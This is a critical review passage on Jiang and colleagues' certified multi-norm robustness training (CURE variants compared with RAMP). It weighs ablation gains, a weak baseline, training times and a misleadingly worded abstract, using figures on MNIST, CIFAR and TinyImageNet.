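Alignment adds 6.8 points of union accuracy and projection adds another 2.7, while L-infinity accuracy stays almost the same. Jiang and colleagues add one technique at a time to the same baseline, so this is better evidence for RAMP's two ideas than RAMP's own comparison with MAX. But they used certified training on a small network, so the gains may not carry over to adversarial training.

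The baseline is also weak. CURE-Random beats CURE-Max by seven points, whereas in adversarial training MAX beats a random draw. CURE-Max's L2 accuracy is so low that it probably selects L-infinity for most images. If so, alignment works partly by restoring the emphasis on L2, which a random split does in less time. On MNIST, an epoch took 101 seconds with CURE-Random, 147 with CURE-Max and 153 with CURE-Scratch.

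CURE-Finetune applies the same losses to an L-infinity-certified network for a fifth as many epochs as CURE-Scratch. It has the highest union accuracy in the table, but its clean accuracy is more than nine points lower than CURE-Scratch's.

Jiang and colleagues' best certified union accuracies are 70.5% on MNIST, 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 23.5% on TinyImageNet. The abstract is worded as if union accuracy reached 32.0%, 25.8% and 10.6%, but those figures are the gains over L-infinity-only training. On TinyImageNet, CURE-Random did best, beating CURE-Scratch by 1.1 points, or two of the 170 test images.

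The gains also depend on how unevenly single-norm training protects against the different norms at the chosen radii. With eps_1 = 0.5, eps_2 = 0.25 and eps_inf = 2/255, training on L-infinity alone gives 60.3% certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10, and CURE-Scratch raises it only to 61.2%. On CIFAR-100 at the same radii, a model trained on L-infinity is least robust to L2 perturbations, and CURE-Scratch raises union accuracy from 14.8% to 30.4%.
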